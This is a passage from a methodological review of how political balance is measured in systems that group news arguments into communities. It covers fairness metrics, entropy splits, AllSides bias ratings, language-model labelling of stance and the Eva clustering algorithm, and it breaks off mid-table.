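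*Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (Arutyunova, Fast and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to extend the idea to three or more colours. One caps each colour's share of a cluster. Another requires every cluster to match the shares in the whole collection, exactly or within set limits. *Fair Algorithms for Clustering* (Bera, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2019) lets the user choose the limits on over- and under-representation. If each leaning had to make up between 20 and 50 per cent of a community, a 3, 2, 5 split would pass and an 8, 1, 1 split would fail. Such limits would supply the cut-off that Saha and colleagues' instructions lack, though someone would still have to justify the numbers.

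Exact matching is often impossible. The 200 gun-control articles divide into 54 left, 45 centre and 101 right, and these numbers have no common factor, so the only set of articles with exactly those proportions is the whole collection. Arutyunova and colleagues solve this by leaving out a few items as "outliers", never from the smallest group. Here, dropping two articles from the right would leave 198, which could form nine groups of 22, each with 6 from the left, 5 from the centre and 11 from the right.

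Forcing clusters to be balanced can make them less coherent. Chierichetti and colleagues show that a fair clustering may have to put an item in a cluster whose centre is not the nearest. A gun-control display, for example, could put an argument about hunting in a cluster on background checks because that cluster had too few arguments from the right. The balance score would rise, but readers would get a worse account of the disagreement over background checks.

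### Which side comes first

All the measures so far give the same result however a system orders the arguments. Search researchers have had to deal with order, because people pay most attention to the top of a list. Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020), in *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, adapt several measures from research on fair rankings. For the simplest, the evaluator picks one viewpoint to protect and finds its share *s* in the whole list of *N* items. At each position *i*, the evaluator also finds its share *s*ᵢ among the first *i* items. The score is:

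score = (1/*Z*) × the sum, from *i* = 1 to *N*, of |*s*ᵢ − *s*| / log₂(*i* + 1)

Dividing by the logarithm gives early positions more weight, so the gap at position 1 counts in full and the gap at position 7 counts for a third. *Z* is the sum for the most unfair order possible, which makes the maximum score 1. A low score means the viewpoint appears in about the same proportion throughout the list.

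Suppose a system lists the ten arguments in the community with counts 3, 2, 5, and the evaluator treats the left as the protected group. The score is 0.60 if the three left arguments come last, 0.28 if they come second, fifth and eighth, and 1.00 if they come first. Purity, entropy and distance are the same in all three cases.

Putting the left first scores worse than putting it last because the formula ignores whether the protected viewpoint gains or loses, and a run of minority arguments at the top departs further from the overall mix than a run of majority ones. Draws and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated rankings of 700 items. The average score reached 1 when the ranking strongly favoured the protected viewpoint, but only 0.55 to 0.85 when it strongly disfavoured it. An evaluator worried about a neglected minority should therefore also check which side the ranking favours.

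Short lists also score badly, however carefully a system arranges them. In the simulation, rankings with no bias averaged about 0.08. A list of ten arguments can't get that close to zero, because the left's share at position 1 must be either 0 or 1.

A more serious limit is that the formula compares the top of the list with the list's own mix. A list with eight left arguments, one from the centre and one from the right can get a fairly low score if the system spreads them out. In *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*, Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) replace the list's own mix with a fixed ideal. They place each search result on a seven-point scale from strongly opposing to strongly supporting, and average three scores. The first measures whether the two sides cancel out, the second whether all seven points get equal shares, and the third whether each point comes with a variety of reasons.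 They accept that the second score will always be high for the first one or two results, because two documents can't cover seven points.

Any such measure also depends on the order in which people read. A logarithmic discount is plausible for a ranked list, but Saha and colleagues showed survey participants STIC's communities as networks of coloured circles, which have no set order. Before choosing the weights, an evaluator would need to find out which circles people open first.

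### Even overall, one-sided inside

Entropy can distinguish an output that is even only overall from one that is also varied inside each community. Let *H* be the entropy of the whole output, *H*ⱼ the entropy of community *j*, and *w*ⱼ that community's share of all the arguments. Then:

*H* = (the sum of *w*ⱼ*H*ⱼ over all communities) + *B*

The sum is the within-community part, the average variety inside a community. *B* is the between-community part, which comes from differences in mix between communities. *B* is known as mutual information, and here it measures how much easier it is to guess an argument's leaning if one knows which community it is in. *From First Principles to Multi-scale Decomposition* (Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte, 2025) studies the same quantity as a measure of residential segregation, with neighbourhoods in place of communities and ethnic groups in place of political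 leanings.

Each row of the next table describes thirty arguments, ten from each side, grouped into three communities of ten. The total entropy is 1.58 bits in every row.

| Communities | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|
| One all left, one all centre, one all right | 0 | 1.58 |
| Each has six from a different side and two from each of the others | 1.37 | 0.21 |
| Each has four from a different side and three from each of the others | 1.57 | 0.01 |

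In the first arrangement all the variety lies between communities. In the last, almost all of it lies inside them.

The split works because entropy always breaks down exactly into a part between larger categories and a part within them. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte cite a theorem that entropy and its multiples are the only continuous measures of diversity with this property. Purity and total variation distance don't have it.

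Splitting a community in two can raise the between-community part, *B*, but never lower it, and if every argument had its own community, *B* would equal the total entropy. Comparing *B* across systems is therefore fair only if they produce similar numbers of communities. *B* is zero when every community has the same mix, even a lopsided one, so an evaluator has to check the mix of the whole output separately.

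Evaluators may also want to know which communities are responsible for a high *B*. The reliable measure for a single community is the relative entropy between its mix and the overall mix. Roberto's warning about entropy applies if they compare the community's entropy with that of the whole output instead. Suppose the whole output leans right, and one community has the left and right shares swapped. The two entropies are equal even though the mixes differ. Sahasrabuddhe and Lambiotte's formulas show that both calculations give *B* when averaged over all communities, weighted by size.

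### Chance in small communities

Ten arguments are few enough for chance to produce a one-sided community. If a program drew ten arguments at random from a pool with the gun-control source mix, the probability that none came from the left would be 0.73¹⁰, or about 4 per cent, and the probability that none came from the centre would be about 8 per cent. Around one draw in eight would lack at least one of the three sides. Saha and colleagues compared systems on up to six communities per topic, and with six random draws the chance that at least one lacks a side is about 54 per cent. Finding such a community in a gun-control display would therefore not, on its own, be a reason to suspect the software.

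The scores also vary by chance. A random community of ten arguments lies 0.17 from the source mix on average, so the distance of 0.21 for the community 4, 3, 3 is only slightly more than chance would produce. With a hundred arguments, the average falls to about 0.05. Randomly sorting thirty arguments, ten from each side, into three communities of ten also creates some separation between them. The between-community part averages about 0.11 bits, about half the 0.21 bits in the second row of the table.

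Purity needs a similar correction. To test whether communities are purer than chance, Citraro and Rossetti compare each community's purity with the overall share of the most common label, which is 0.505 for gun control. But in a small sample, one side is usually overrepresented by chance, so ten random gun-control arguments have an average purity of about 0.55. A fairer test would shuffle the labels many times while keeping the community sizes fixed, then compare the system's score with the shuffled scores.

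The random figures are a useful baseline, but real communities aren't random draws, because software groups arguments by topic and some topics attract one side more than the other. A departure from the baseline in a single community of ten arguments usually needs no explanation, but a large departure across many communities does. The cause could be the topics, the grouping method or the way the system shortens its groups.

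### What counting cannot see

Every formula here treats two arguments with the same label as interchangeable. A display could match its reference mix exactly while pairing the left's best case for background checks with the right's weakest case against them. Some counted items may not be arguments. One gun-control community that Saha and colleagues print, labelled right and centre-aligned, includes the news that two large retailers had restricted gun sales after a school shooting. That sentence counts towards a side's total even though it gives no reason for or against anything.

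Five arguments can also amount to one reason. If all five from the right say that the Second Amendment protects gun ownership, while five from the left cite suicides, mass shootings, domestic violence, police safety and accidents, the counts are equal even though the left gives a wider range of reasons. The third score in Draws and colleagues' 2023 measure is meant to capture this difference. It uses seven broad kinds of reason, such as moral, economic and civic, and measures how evenly they appear at each point on the stance scale. Two quite different economic reasons still count as the same kind. The kinds are also harder to label than stance. After discussing their disagreements, six experts reached an alpha of 0.90 on stance but between 0.36 and 0.86 on the kinds of reason.

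Wording can favour a side without changing any count. Another of Saha and colleagues' examples, from a rival system based on ChatGPT, is a community labelled centre-aligned. Its heading states that waiting periods and a higher minimum age for buying rifles can help prevent violence, while the first argument beneath it reports a court ruling in favour of people who want to carry guns openly. The community counts as wholly centre-aligned, although its heading argues for stricter laws.

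Position weights account for which side comes first, but not for whether one argument is meant to answer another. In Misra and colleagues' pair of arguments on gun bans, the second, about murder rates, is a reply to the first. If a system reverses the two, the reply comes before the claim it answers, and a reader may take the claim as the rebuttal.

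## How reliable are left, centre and right labels?

A measured mix of left, centre and right arguments is only as reliable as the labels used to measure it. In Saha and colleagues' gun-control collection, every argument has the label of its article, and the article labels come from AllSides, an American company that rates the political bias of news outlets. Many other researchers also rely on AllSides. For *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) gathered 12 datasets for training software to recognise political leaning, seven of which use AllSides labels. A fault in these ratings, or in how researchers apply them to single sentences, would therefore affect much of the field.

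### How AllSides rates an outlet

AllSides labels each outlet Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right or Right. One of its main methods is the blind bias survey, in which members of the public rate headlines and articles after the company removes names, logos and other signs of the source. For a survey in August and September 2025, AllSides (2025) recruited 543 people and chose 12 pieces of content, mostly headlines, from each of five outlets. It averaged the ratings within each political group, combined the groups and converted the result to a scale from −9 (furthest left) to +9 (furthest right). Scores between −1 and +1 count as Center, while Left begins at −3 and Right at +3.

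The survey confirmed four of the five existing ratings. The exception was the opinion section of the Wall Street Journal, which AllSides had rated Lean Right. Participants rated it −2.76, near the border between Lean Left and Left, and AllSides said the result needed further editorial review. Twelve items may be too few to represent an opinion section, and AllSides lists the small snapshot of content as a limitation of these surveys.

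For three of the five outlets, the category also depended on the raters' own politics. Participants on the right rated Blaze Media as Lean Right, while every other group rated it as Right. Those on the left or leaning left rated ZeroHedge as Right, and everyone else chose Lean Right. For the Wall Street Journal's opinion pieces, people on the right or leaning right chose Left, and the others chose Lean Left. The company doesn't dispute this. It says that no strictly accurate measure of bias exists and that its ratings reflect the average judgement of Americans.

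In the second main method, the editorial review, AllSides assembles six to nine trained panellists, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right, who first judge an outlet alone and then discuss it. Each panellist gives a score, and the company averages the scores within each political group before averaging the three groups. The panel can change the result only if everyone agrees. In mid-2025 the panel's scale ran from −6 to +6, with the same category boundaries as the survey. Center therefore took up a sixth of the panel's scale but only a ninth of the survey's, so an outlet's category could depend partly on the method.

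In February 2026 AllSides (2026) announced a quicker version, the editorial review survey. Six reviewers, two each from the left, centre and right, separately rate 15 headlines and 7 full articles drawn at random from several days of an outlet's homepage. Articles count for more than headlines. Unlike participants in the blind survey, the reviewers see the articles in their original format. The Bulwark was the first outlet rated this way, and it moved from Lean Right to Left with a score of −3.57. Two of the six reviewers rated it Lean Left on average, and the other four rated it Left.

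This change is awkward for anyone who labels articles by their outlet's rating. The same Bulwark article would count as right-wing before the review and left-wing after it. The outlet may have moved politically, or the old rating may have been wrong. A researcher labelling articles from several years ago would need to know which, and should at least record the date of the ratings.

A rating for a whole opinion section may not fit every column in it. AllSides often rates opinion sections separately from news pages, giving the editorial board about 60 per cent of the weight. It has rated the New York Times opinion section Left while acknowledging that some of the columnists are conservative. If researchers applied that rating to every column, they would count a conservative's case for gun rights as a left-wing argument. They could avoid this mistake for some columnists by using the individual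 ratings AllSides gives them.

Outside opinion of AllSides is mixed. Two experts interviewed by Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, praised the stated methods of AllSides and its rival Ad Fontes, but neither company explicitly rates editorial standards. *Bias Busters* (2025), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that AllSides earns most of its revenue from services to clients such as Newsweek and the Associated Press, so it has commercial ties to the industry it rates. The company's editor-in-chief, Henry Brechter, told the magazine that the current system is "too confined to the left/right binary".

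Ad Fontes builds its outlet scores from ratings of individual articles. According to the University of Northern Iowa's *accuracy and bias* guide, at least three analysts rate every article, one each from the left, centre and right. This is closer to what a grouping system needs, because each article gets its own rating before the outlet does.

### From the outlet to the article

For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) downloaded 34,737 articles with their labels from AllSides, covering 73 outlets and 109 topics. Only 1,080 articles, or 3.11 per cent, had a label that differed from their outlet's. Baly and colleagues concluded that the outlet's label is generally a safe guess for an article's label, with many exceptions. Volf and Simko cite the figure to justify accepting outlet labels in their own data. Saha and colleagues later took their gun-control articles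 from the AllSides dataset that Baly and colleagues had compiled.

The figure of 3.11 per cent is reassuring only if somebody judged the articles independently of their outlets. Baly and colleagues describe a rigorous process that included blind surveys and editorial reviews, but AllSides presents those as methods for rating outlets and writers. In *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023), who collected 21,747 articles from the same site, report instead that four expert annotators tagged the articles. If an article normally started with its outlet's label, 3.11 per cent would be the rate at which someone changed that label, and the share of articles that really differ from their outlet could be much higher.

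An experiment by Baly and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict an article's label from its text, and tested it on 100 articles from each of 12 outlets. They trained one version on data that included other articles from those outlets, and another on data that included none. In both versions, they removed outlet and author names from the text.

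| What the prediction used | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest label | 41.7 |
| Article text, familiar outlets | 79.8 |
| Article text, unseen outlets | 36.8 |
| Article text, unseen outlets, with training against recognising the outlet | 51.4 |
| Profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers, without the article | 62.7 |
| Follower profiles and article text, with the same training | 72.0 |

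The model labelled articles correctly four times in five when it had seen the outlet in training, but on unseen outlets it did worse than always guessing the most common label. It seems to have learned to recognise each outlet's style and apply that outlet's label. In a separate test, BERT identified the correct outlet out of 73 about 80 per cent of the time.

To discourage this shortcut, the researchers trained the model on sets of three articles. The model had to represent the first article as more similar to the second, which had the same leaning but came from a different outlet, than to the third, which came from the same outlet but had a different leaning. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 51.4 per cent, but the profiles of an outlet's Twitter followers, without any article text, predicted the labels more accurately.

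These results suggest that the labels contain a lot of information about outlets and less about the wording of each article. They don't show that the labels are wrong, because BERT is a weak model by current standards, the test covered only 12 outlets, and an outlet can lean left or right in ways that no single article reveals. AllSides asks its panellists to consider which stories an outlet chooses, where it places them and what it omits. An outlet's label may be partly due to its habit of ignoring certain shootings, for example, but a sentence from one of its articles about a gun law wouldn't show that habit.

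Baly and colleagues describe stronger evidence against giving articles their outlet's label, from a 2019 competition to detect extremely one-sided news. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles labelled according to their outlet and 1,273 labelled by hand. The top systems all performed best when trained only on the hand-labelled articles.

### What newer classifiers achieve

Volf and Simko trained larger, more recent models on ten datasets of news, tweets, party platforms and other American texts. Their best model correctly labelled 89 per cent of a test sample from Baly and colleagues' dataset after training on other articles from that dataset. When they left the dataset out of the training, the model's F1 score fell to 64. F1 is lower when a model misses texts that belong to a class or includes texts that don't, and random guessing among three equal classes would score about 33.

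Volf and Simko's test on an unfamiliar dataset was probably easier than the 2020 test, so their score of 64 is not clear evidence of progress. Baly and colleagues left whole outlets out of training, whereas Volf and Simko left out only a dataset. Their remaining training data included other collections of American news with AllSides labels, which may well have covered the same outlets. They say they have not yet done the tests needed to rule out that their models learned outlet characteristics instead of political leaning.

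Their results on Haak and Schaer's dataset are less encouraging. The best model reached only 58 per cent accuracy after training on that dataset, and an F1 score of 42 without that training. The texts average 66 words, compared with more than 1,000 in Baly and colleagues' dataset, so each contains less evidence. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the same model got 82 per cent on politicians' tweets averaging 18 words, though the tweets only had to be sorted into left and right. A grouping system has to sort sentences, often shorter than 66 words, into three classes.

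### Three meanings of "centre"

The centre label causes problems even when everyone applies it carefully, because researchers define it differently. *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (AllSides, 2019) explains that a Center outlet doesn't predictably tilt towards either side. It may show little bias, or publish some pieces biased to the left and others to the right. A commentator who supports both gun ownership and universal healthcare could also get a Center rating.

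Baly and colleagues took their labels from AllSides but defined the centre class as articles biased towards a centrist political ideology, excluding texts that merely lack political bias, such as sports reports. Saha and colleagues used articles from that dataset but told their survey participants that centre arguments show little political bias or balance left and right perspectives. The meaning of an article's centre label therefore changed twice, first between AllSides and the dataset, then between the dataset and the survey.

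The table applies each definition to an invented example from the gun debate.

| Text | No predictable tilt in the outlet | Centrist ideology | Little bias, or both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that a state has raised the age for buying rifles | Depends on the outlet | No | Yes |
| A case for modest regulation as the sensible middle way | Depends on the outlet | Yes | Only if it balances both sides |
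| A fierce attack on all gun control, in an outlet that also prints the opposite view | Yes, if the article inherits the label | No | No |

The last row shows that the company's definition can't work for single arguments, because having no predictable tilt is a property of many pieces taken together. An outlet could earn a Center rating by publishing one strongly left-wing column for every strongly right-wing one. A system that gave each column its outlet's rating would then label them all Center, even though none of them is centrist.

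Averaging can produce a similar result. If half the participants in a survey rated an outlet +4 and the other half −4, the outlet would score 0 and count as Center, although no participant thought it was centrist.

Evaluators who want equal thirds should therefore say whether "centre" means arguments for compromise or neutral reporting. Ten arguments for compromise would add a third position to a gun-control display, while ten neutral news reports would add none and could take up space that left-wing and right-wing arguments might have used.

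### Factual sentences with inherited labels

In an earlier version of their work, Saha and colleagues used a model to predict the stance of each argument separately. For the 2026 system, they switched to inherited labels to focus on comparing arguments across articles. They acknowledge that this simplification may misrepresent articles that contain several stances. It also assigns a political side to plain facts, as the gun-control communities they publish show.

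One of these communities, produced by a rival system, is labelled "left-aligned". Four of its five printed sentences mainly report facts: a poll of Texas voters, a new state law, a court ruling that upheld a ban on gun sales to users of medical marijuana, and a politician's summary of who may not legally buy guns. The centre-aligned community described earlier includes a sentence reporting the ruling in favour of carrying guns openly. The sentences about the two rulings have different labels, though a reporter at any outlet could have written either.

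The centre-aligned community also includes a report that Wayne LaPierre, then head of the National Rifle Association, had echoed Donald Trump's call to arm teachers. Most readers would put that proposal on the right, but it counts as centre because the article that reported it was classed as centre.

Haak and Schaer suspected a similar problem when they trained pairs of language models to imitate left-wing and right-wing wording. The two models in a pair differed more when trained on headlines alone than on full articles. Haak and Schaer think this is because articles often quote people the author disagrees with, so text labelled left contains a good deal of right-wing language. They didn't test this by removing the quotations, but it fits with how journalists write.

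Inherited labels can also make a community look politically balanced when it contains no disagreement. Suppose a left, a centre and a right outlet each report that a court has struck down a state's gun law. Because the sentences are similar, a grouping system will probably put them in the same community. That community will be one third left, one third centre and one third right, which gives it the highest possible entropy, even though all three outlets are reporting the same fact. The better the software is at finding similar sentences, the more of these communities it is likely to produce.

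### Labels for single arguments

One way to assign left, centre and right labels is to judge each argument by its own words. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, did this for 23,228 arguments from 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. They asked 22 language models to place every argument on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or to answer "NA" if it had no political content. Each model scored each argument five times, giving about 2.5 million answers.

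The researchers then checked the models' answers against human judgments in two stages. In the first, 600 crowd workers in Britain judged whether 1,000 arguments were political, with three workers judging each argument. The models had confidently classed 400 of the arguments as political and 400 as apolitical, and were split on the other 200.

Agreement between the three people was poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.305. All three gave the same answer for 48.5 per cent of the arguments, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin. Leaving out the 200 difficult cases raised alpha only to 0.317, so arguments that were easy for the models were often unclear to people.

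The models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.578 on the 800 clearer cases. The paper's abstract describes this figure as agreement between people and models, but the results section describes it as agreement among models. The median between people and models on those cases was 0.424. Most of the leading models matched the majority human answer about 71 per cent of the time.

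If people can't agree whether a sentence is political, a system that must label every sentence left, centre or right may choose "centre" only because it has no better label. Some of the smaller models in the study gave a political score to the words "I agree". A fourth label for sentences with no leaning would help, although the low agreement suggests that people would often disagree about when to use it.

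In the second stage, Robinson and colleagues took 100 arguments that all three people had called political and asked 936 crowd workers to compare them two at a time. Some workers chose the more left-wing argument in each pair and others chose the more right-wing one, but all could answer that the two were equal. The workers compared 934 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and each pair got three judgements for each version of the question.

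A standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns such comparisons into a ranking. It gives every argument *i* a position θᵢ, chosen so that the following formula fits the judgements as well as possible:

probability that *i* is judged further right than *j* = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

The method ranks an argument high if people usually judge it to be the more right-wing of a pair, and it estimates missing comparisons from the ones people made. When reversed, the ranking from the "more left-wing" question agreed closely with the ranking from the "more right-wing" question, with an alpha of 0.889.

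### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Raters who score arguments may interpret the numbers differently. Suppose one rater gives three arguments 20, 50 and 70, and another gives them 40, 65 and 90. They agree about the order, but if scores below 33 are left and scores above 67 are right, the first rater has put one argument in each group, while the second has put two in the centre and one on the right. Asking raters which argument is further right avoids this problem because they don't need to share a scale.

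The figures 0.305 and 0.889 measure different kinds of agreement, so the difference between them does not show how much was gained by switching methods. The first measures how far individual people agree that an argument is political, while the second measures how far two rankings agree, each built from about 2,800 judgements of arguments that people had already agreed were political. Robinson and colleagues never asked people to score arguments from 0 to 100, so their study has no human scores to set beside the comparisons. They favour comparisons partly because older psychological research found them easier and more reliable than absolute ratings.

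People often disagreed about single pairs of arguments, too. All three people gave the same answer for 27.9 per cent of pairs when asked which argument was more left-wing, and for 22.5 per cent when asked which was more right-wing. If they had chosen at random among the three possible answers, they would have all agreed 11 per cent of the time. The rankings were stable because each argument appeared in about 19 pairs, so individual disagreements could cancel out.

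Single models' rankings agreed with the human ranking at between 0.52 and 0.80, and combining models gave about 0.80. The abstract reports 0.86 for the best model, but that figure covers only pairs on which both the people and the models were confident. Models did much less well on individual pairs, where the best ones in the published results had an F1 score of about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A model can therefore put 100 arguments in roughly the right order and still be poor at identifying which of two is further right.

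Comparing arguments in pairs also takes more work for a grouping system, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of arguments. Saha and colleagues extracted more than 700 arguments per topic in their main dataset, and 700 arguments make 244,650 pairs. Raters don't need to compare them all, but by the rule of thumb that Robinson and colleagues cite, they would still need to compare about 4,600 pairs, with each judged several times.

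The other drawback is that a ranking has no boundaries. It can show that one argument is to the left of another, but not whether either belongs to the left. To get three labels, someone has to decide where the centre begins and ends, and moving those points changes how many arguments get each label. An argument with a score of 62 is in the centre if the right begins at 67, but on the right if it begins at 60.

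### Language models as labellers

Robinson and colleagues based their scoring method on *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023). Le Mens and Gallego asked language models to place 900 tweets by members of the US Congress on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), and compared their answers with ratings from 597 people. Each tweet had about 20 ratings. The best models' scores had a correlation above 0.90 with the average human ratings.

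For a single tweet, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four people's ratings. Labelling the tweets cost $1.50 with GPT-4 and £1,626 with human raters. The researchers chose tweets posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised them. They also scored whole documents by averaging the model's answers for each sentence, and the results were close to expert codings of 18 British party manifestos.

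These results are strong, and they came from models from 2024 or earlier. They are better evidence that models can order texts than that they can divide them into three classes. Part of any correlation across Congress comes from the gap between the two parties, so a model can do well by recognising which party a tweet sounds like. Le Mens and Gallego therefore also measured correlations within each party, and the best models still captured differences there. But averaging over a manifesto or 100 tweets removes errors that would remain in a display of ten arguments.

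Correlation also can't detect a consistent shift to the left or right, which is the error that matters most for political balance. Suppose a model scores every argument ten points further right than people do. Its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs. But with boundaries at 33 and 67, an argument that people place at 30 would move from left to centre, and one at 60 would move from centre to right. The display would appear to contain more right-wing arguments than it does, and a developer trying to restore balance would remove some of them.

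Robinson and colleagues suggest that ambiguous arguments explain more of the disagreement between models and people than systematic ideological bias does. Many models agreed more closely with the human ranking when the researchers looked only at confident cases, which supports this explanation. But the result doesn't rule out a general shift to one side, because the researchers measured agreement between rankings, and rankings stay the same if a model places every argument further left or right by the same amount.

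A direct test would compare a model's labels with those of raters from across the political spectrum and count the errors in each direction. The raters need to come from all sides because their politics affect where they place a text, as the AllSides survey showed. If the model called 20 per cent of right-wing arguments centrist but only 5 per cent of left-wing ones, it would be biased even if its overall accuracy were high.

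### What label errors do to the mix

If 80 per cent of labels are correct and the errors are split evenly between the two wrong labels, then in a community made up entirely of left-wing arguments, 80 per cent will be labelled left, 10 per cent centre and 10 per cent right. The community will appear to include all three leanings when it has only one.

The general rule follows from adding up the correct and incorrect labels. If *a* is the share of labels that are right and *s* is a side's true share, the share an evaluator will see, on average, is:

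observed share = *a* × *s* + ((1 − *a*)/2) × (1 − *s*)

Suppose each side's arguments are labelled correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are split evenly between the other two labels. A side with a true share *s* will then have a measured share of 0.8*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.7*s*. The first term counts that side's correctly labelled arguments, and the second counts arguments from the other two sides that were given its label by mistake. A true share of one third is measured correctly, but the gap between any other share and one third shrinks by 30 per cent. A community that is 80 per cent left, 10 per cent centre and 10 per cent right will be measured as 66, 17 and 17 per cent. At 60 per cent accuracy, the gap shrinks by 60 per cent. At one-third accuracy, the labels are random and every community looks balanced.

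Random errors therefore make a system look more balanced than it is whenever the evaluator's standard is equal thirds. They affect the names of communities even more. If a community contains ten arguments, all of them left, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will be labelled centre and at least one right. Saha and colleagues' formal definition would then class the community as "mixed".

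Labelling errors also make communities look more mixed than they are. Suppose a system groups arguments into three communities of ten, each drawn entirely from a different side. If the labels in each community put eight arguments on the correct side and one on each of the other two, the between-community part of the entropy falls from 1.58 bits to 0.66. An evaluator might conclude that the system partly mixes the sides when it has kept them entirely apart.

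An evaluator who knows how accurate the labels are can estimate the true share of a label from its observed share. At 80 per cent accuracy, the true share is about (observed share − 0.1)/0.7, so an observed 45 per cent means about 50 per cent. This correction is useful for a whole output with hundreds of arguments, but it fails for small communities, where an observed share of zero would give a true share of minus 14 per cent.

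Real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly, because a left-wing argument is easier to mistake for a centrist one than for a right-wing one. The best classifier in Baly and colleagues' study seems to have followed this pattern. It mislabelled 28 per cent of articles, but its average error was 0.29 steps on the three-step scale, so it put only about one article in a hundred on the opposite side. If 20 per cent of the arguments in each group were mislabelled, with all left and right errors going to the centre and centre errors split equally between left and right, a community divided equally among the three groups would appear to be 30 per cent left, 40 per cent centre and 30 per cent right.

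If labelling errors mainly affect one side, a balanced community will look biased. For example, if a community has ten arguments from each leaning and two from the right are mislabelled as centre, the count becomes 10 left, 12 centre and 8 right. When arguments inherit their labels from articles, such errors can occur in batches, because one wrong article label affects every argument taken from that article.

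An evaluator can find out which kind of error is present by having people label a sample by hand. If accuracy is around 80 per cent, 100 arguments from each leaning would be enough to estimate the accuracy for that leaning to within about eight percentage points. Labelling these 300 arguments is well within the budget of most studies. The raters should not see the outlet's name, since they may then copy its label, and they should be able to answer that a sentence has no leaning.

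## An experiment on grouping arguments into communities

Saha and colleagues' system, STIC, uses inherited political labels both to form its groups and to describe them, so faults in the labels can change which arguments a reader sees side by side. In a small survey, nine people compared STIC with two rival systems, and neither rival scored higher for diversity of viewpoints on any of the five topics. This is promising for a tool meant to show people several sides of an issue, but the survey did not measure political balance directly, and the rivals looked quite different on screen.

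### From articles to a network

STIC first uses rhetorical parsing to turn each article into a tree of sentences. Rhetorical parsing identifies how the parts of a text relate, for example whether one sentence justifies or elaborates on another. The sentences nearest the root of the tree express the article's central claim. For the AllSides articles, Saha and colleagues kept only sentences within two levels of the root, which gave more than 700 arguments per topic. The 200 gun-control articles contain about 7,250 sentences, so this step kept roughly one in ten.

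This method needs no training data, but it picks sentences by their place in the article, not by whether they give a reason. The central sentence of a news report usually states what happened, which may be why plain news items turn up among STIC's "arguments". If quotations from opponents sit low in the tree, the cut would also remove them, and the inherited labels would fit the remaining sentences better than they fit the whole article. Saha and colleagues didn't test this.

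STIC then links arguments from different articles in four ways:

- A topic link joins arguments that a topic-finding program puts under the same sub-topic, such as the Second Amendment.
- A semantic link joins arguments whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.7.
- A keyword link joins arguments that share an important phrase, such as "gun sales".
- An entity link joins arguments that mention the same person, place or organisation. The software treats "NRA" and the group's full name as the same thing.

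None of these uses the political labels. However, STIC also keeps the links between sentences of the same article. Those sentences all inherit the same label, so the links never connect arguments with different labels, which biases the network towards one-sided groups before grouping starts. With 700 arguments from 200 articles, there would be about 500 of these links. That may not matter much, since a single sub-topic with 50 arguments produces 1,225 topic links, but Saha and colleagues don't report how many links of each kind their networks contain.

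Links between articles can also be weak. In one community on education, a sentence about school shooters appears with others about textbook errors and the political activity of labour unions. Saha and colleagues found that the generic topic "education" was their main connection. A community like that might contain all three political leanings simply because it covers such varied subjects.

### How Eva forms the communities

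To divide the network, STIC uses Eva, Citraro and Rossetti's algorithm. Eva tries to find the division with the highest score *Z*:

*Z* = α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*

*P* is the average purity of the communities and *Q* is their modularity. The weight α runs from 0 to 1. At 0, Eva works like Louvain, a popular algorithm that uses only the links. At 1, it joins connected arguments that share a label, regardless of how dense the links are. Saha and colleagues chose 0.5, the default in CDlib, the software library they used.

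Modularity is high when more links fall inside communities than chance would put there. For a network with *m* links, one way to write it is:

*Q* = the sum, over all communities, of *L*/*m* − (*D*/2*m*)²

Here *L* is the number of links inside a community, and *D* is the number of link ends attached to its arguments. *L*/*m* is the share of all links that fall inside the community. The squared term is roughly the share expected if someone cut every link in half and joined the halves at random. Subtracting it stops a community from scoring well just because its arguments have many links.

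Suppose a network has six arguments about guns. Three concern the Second Amendment, two from the left and one from the right. The other three concern gun laws abroad, one from the left and two from the right. Each argument is linked to the other two on its topic, and a seventh link joins the right-wing Second Amendment argument to a right-wing argument about laws abroad. Grouping by topic puts three links and seven link ends in each community, so *Q* is 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or 0.36.

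| Division | Modularity | Purity | *Z* at α = 0.5 | *Z* at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, by topic | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Two groups, by political side | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| By topic, with the right-wing Second Amendment argument on its own | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Grouping the six arguments by topic scores better than grouping them by side when the setting is 0.5, but grouping by side scores better at 0.8. The switch happens at about 0.57. A developer could therefore get mixed communities or one-sided ones from the same arguments by changing this one setting.

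The last row shows a drawback of the score, which can favour splitting off a single argument. Eva's purity is an unweighted average over communities, so a community of one argument counts as perfectly pure and raises the average. At 0.5, the best of the three divisions separates the lone right-wing argument from the two it disagrees with. Eva might not find that division in practice, because it doesn't check every possible one. It starts with every argument in its own community, moves each one to the neighbouring community that raises *Z* most, then treats the resulting communities as single nodes and repeats the process.

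Some evidence on how much the purity term matters at STIC's setting comes from other kinds of network. In *Identifying and exploiting homogeneous communities in labeled networks*, Citraro and Rossetti (2020) compared Eva with Louvain on four networks in which each node had one label.

| Network and label | Purity, Louvain | Purity, Eva at 0.5 | Purity, Eva at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
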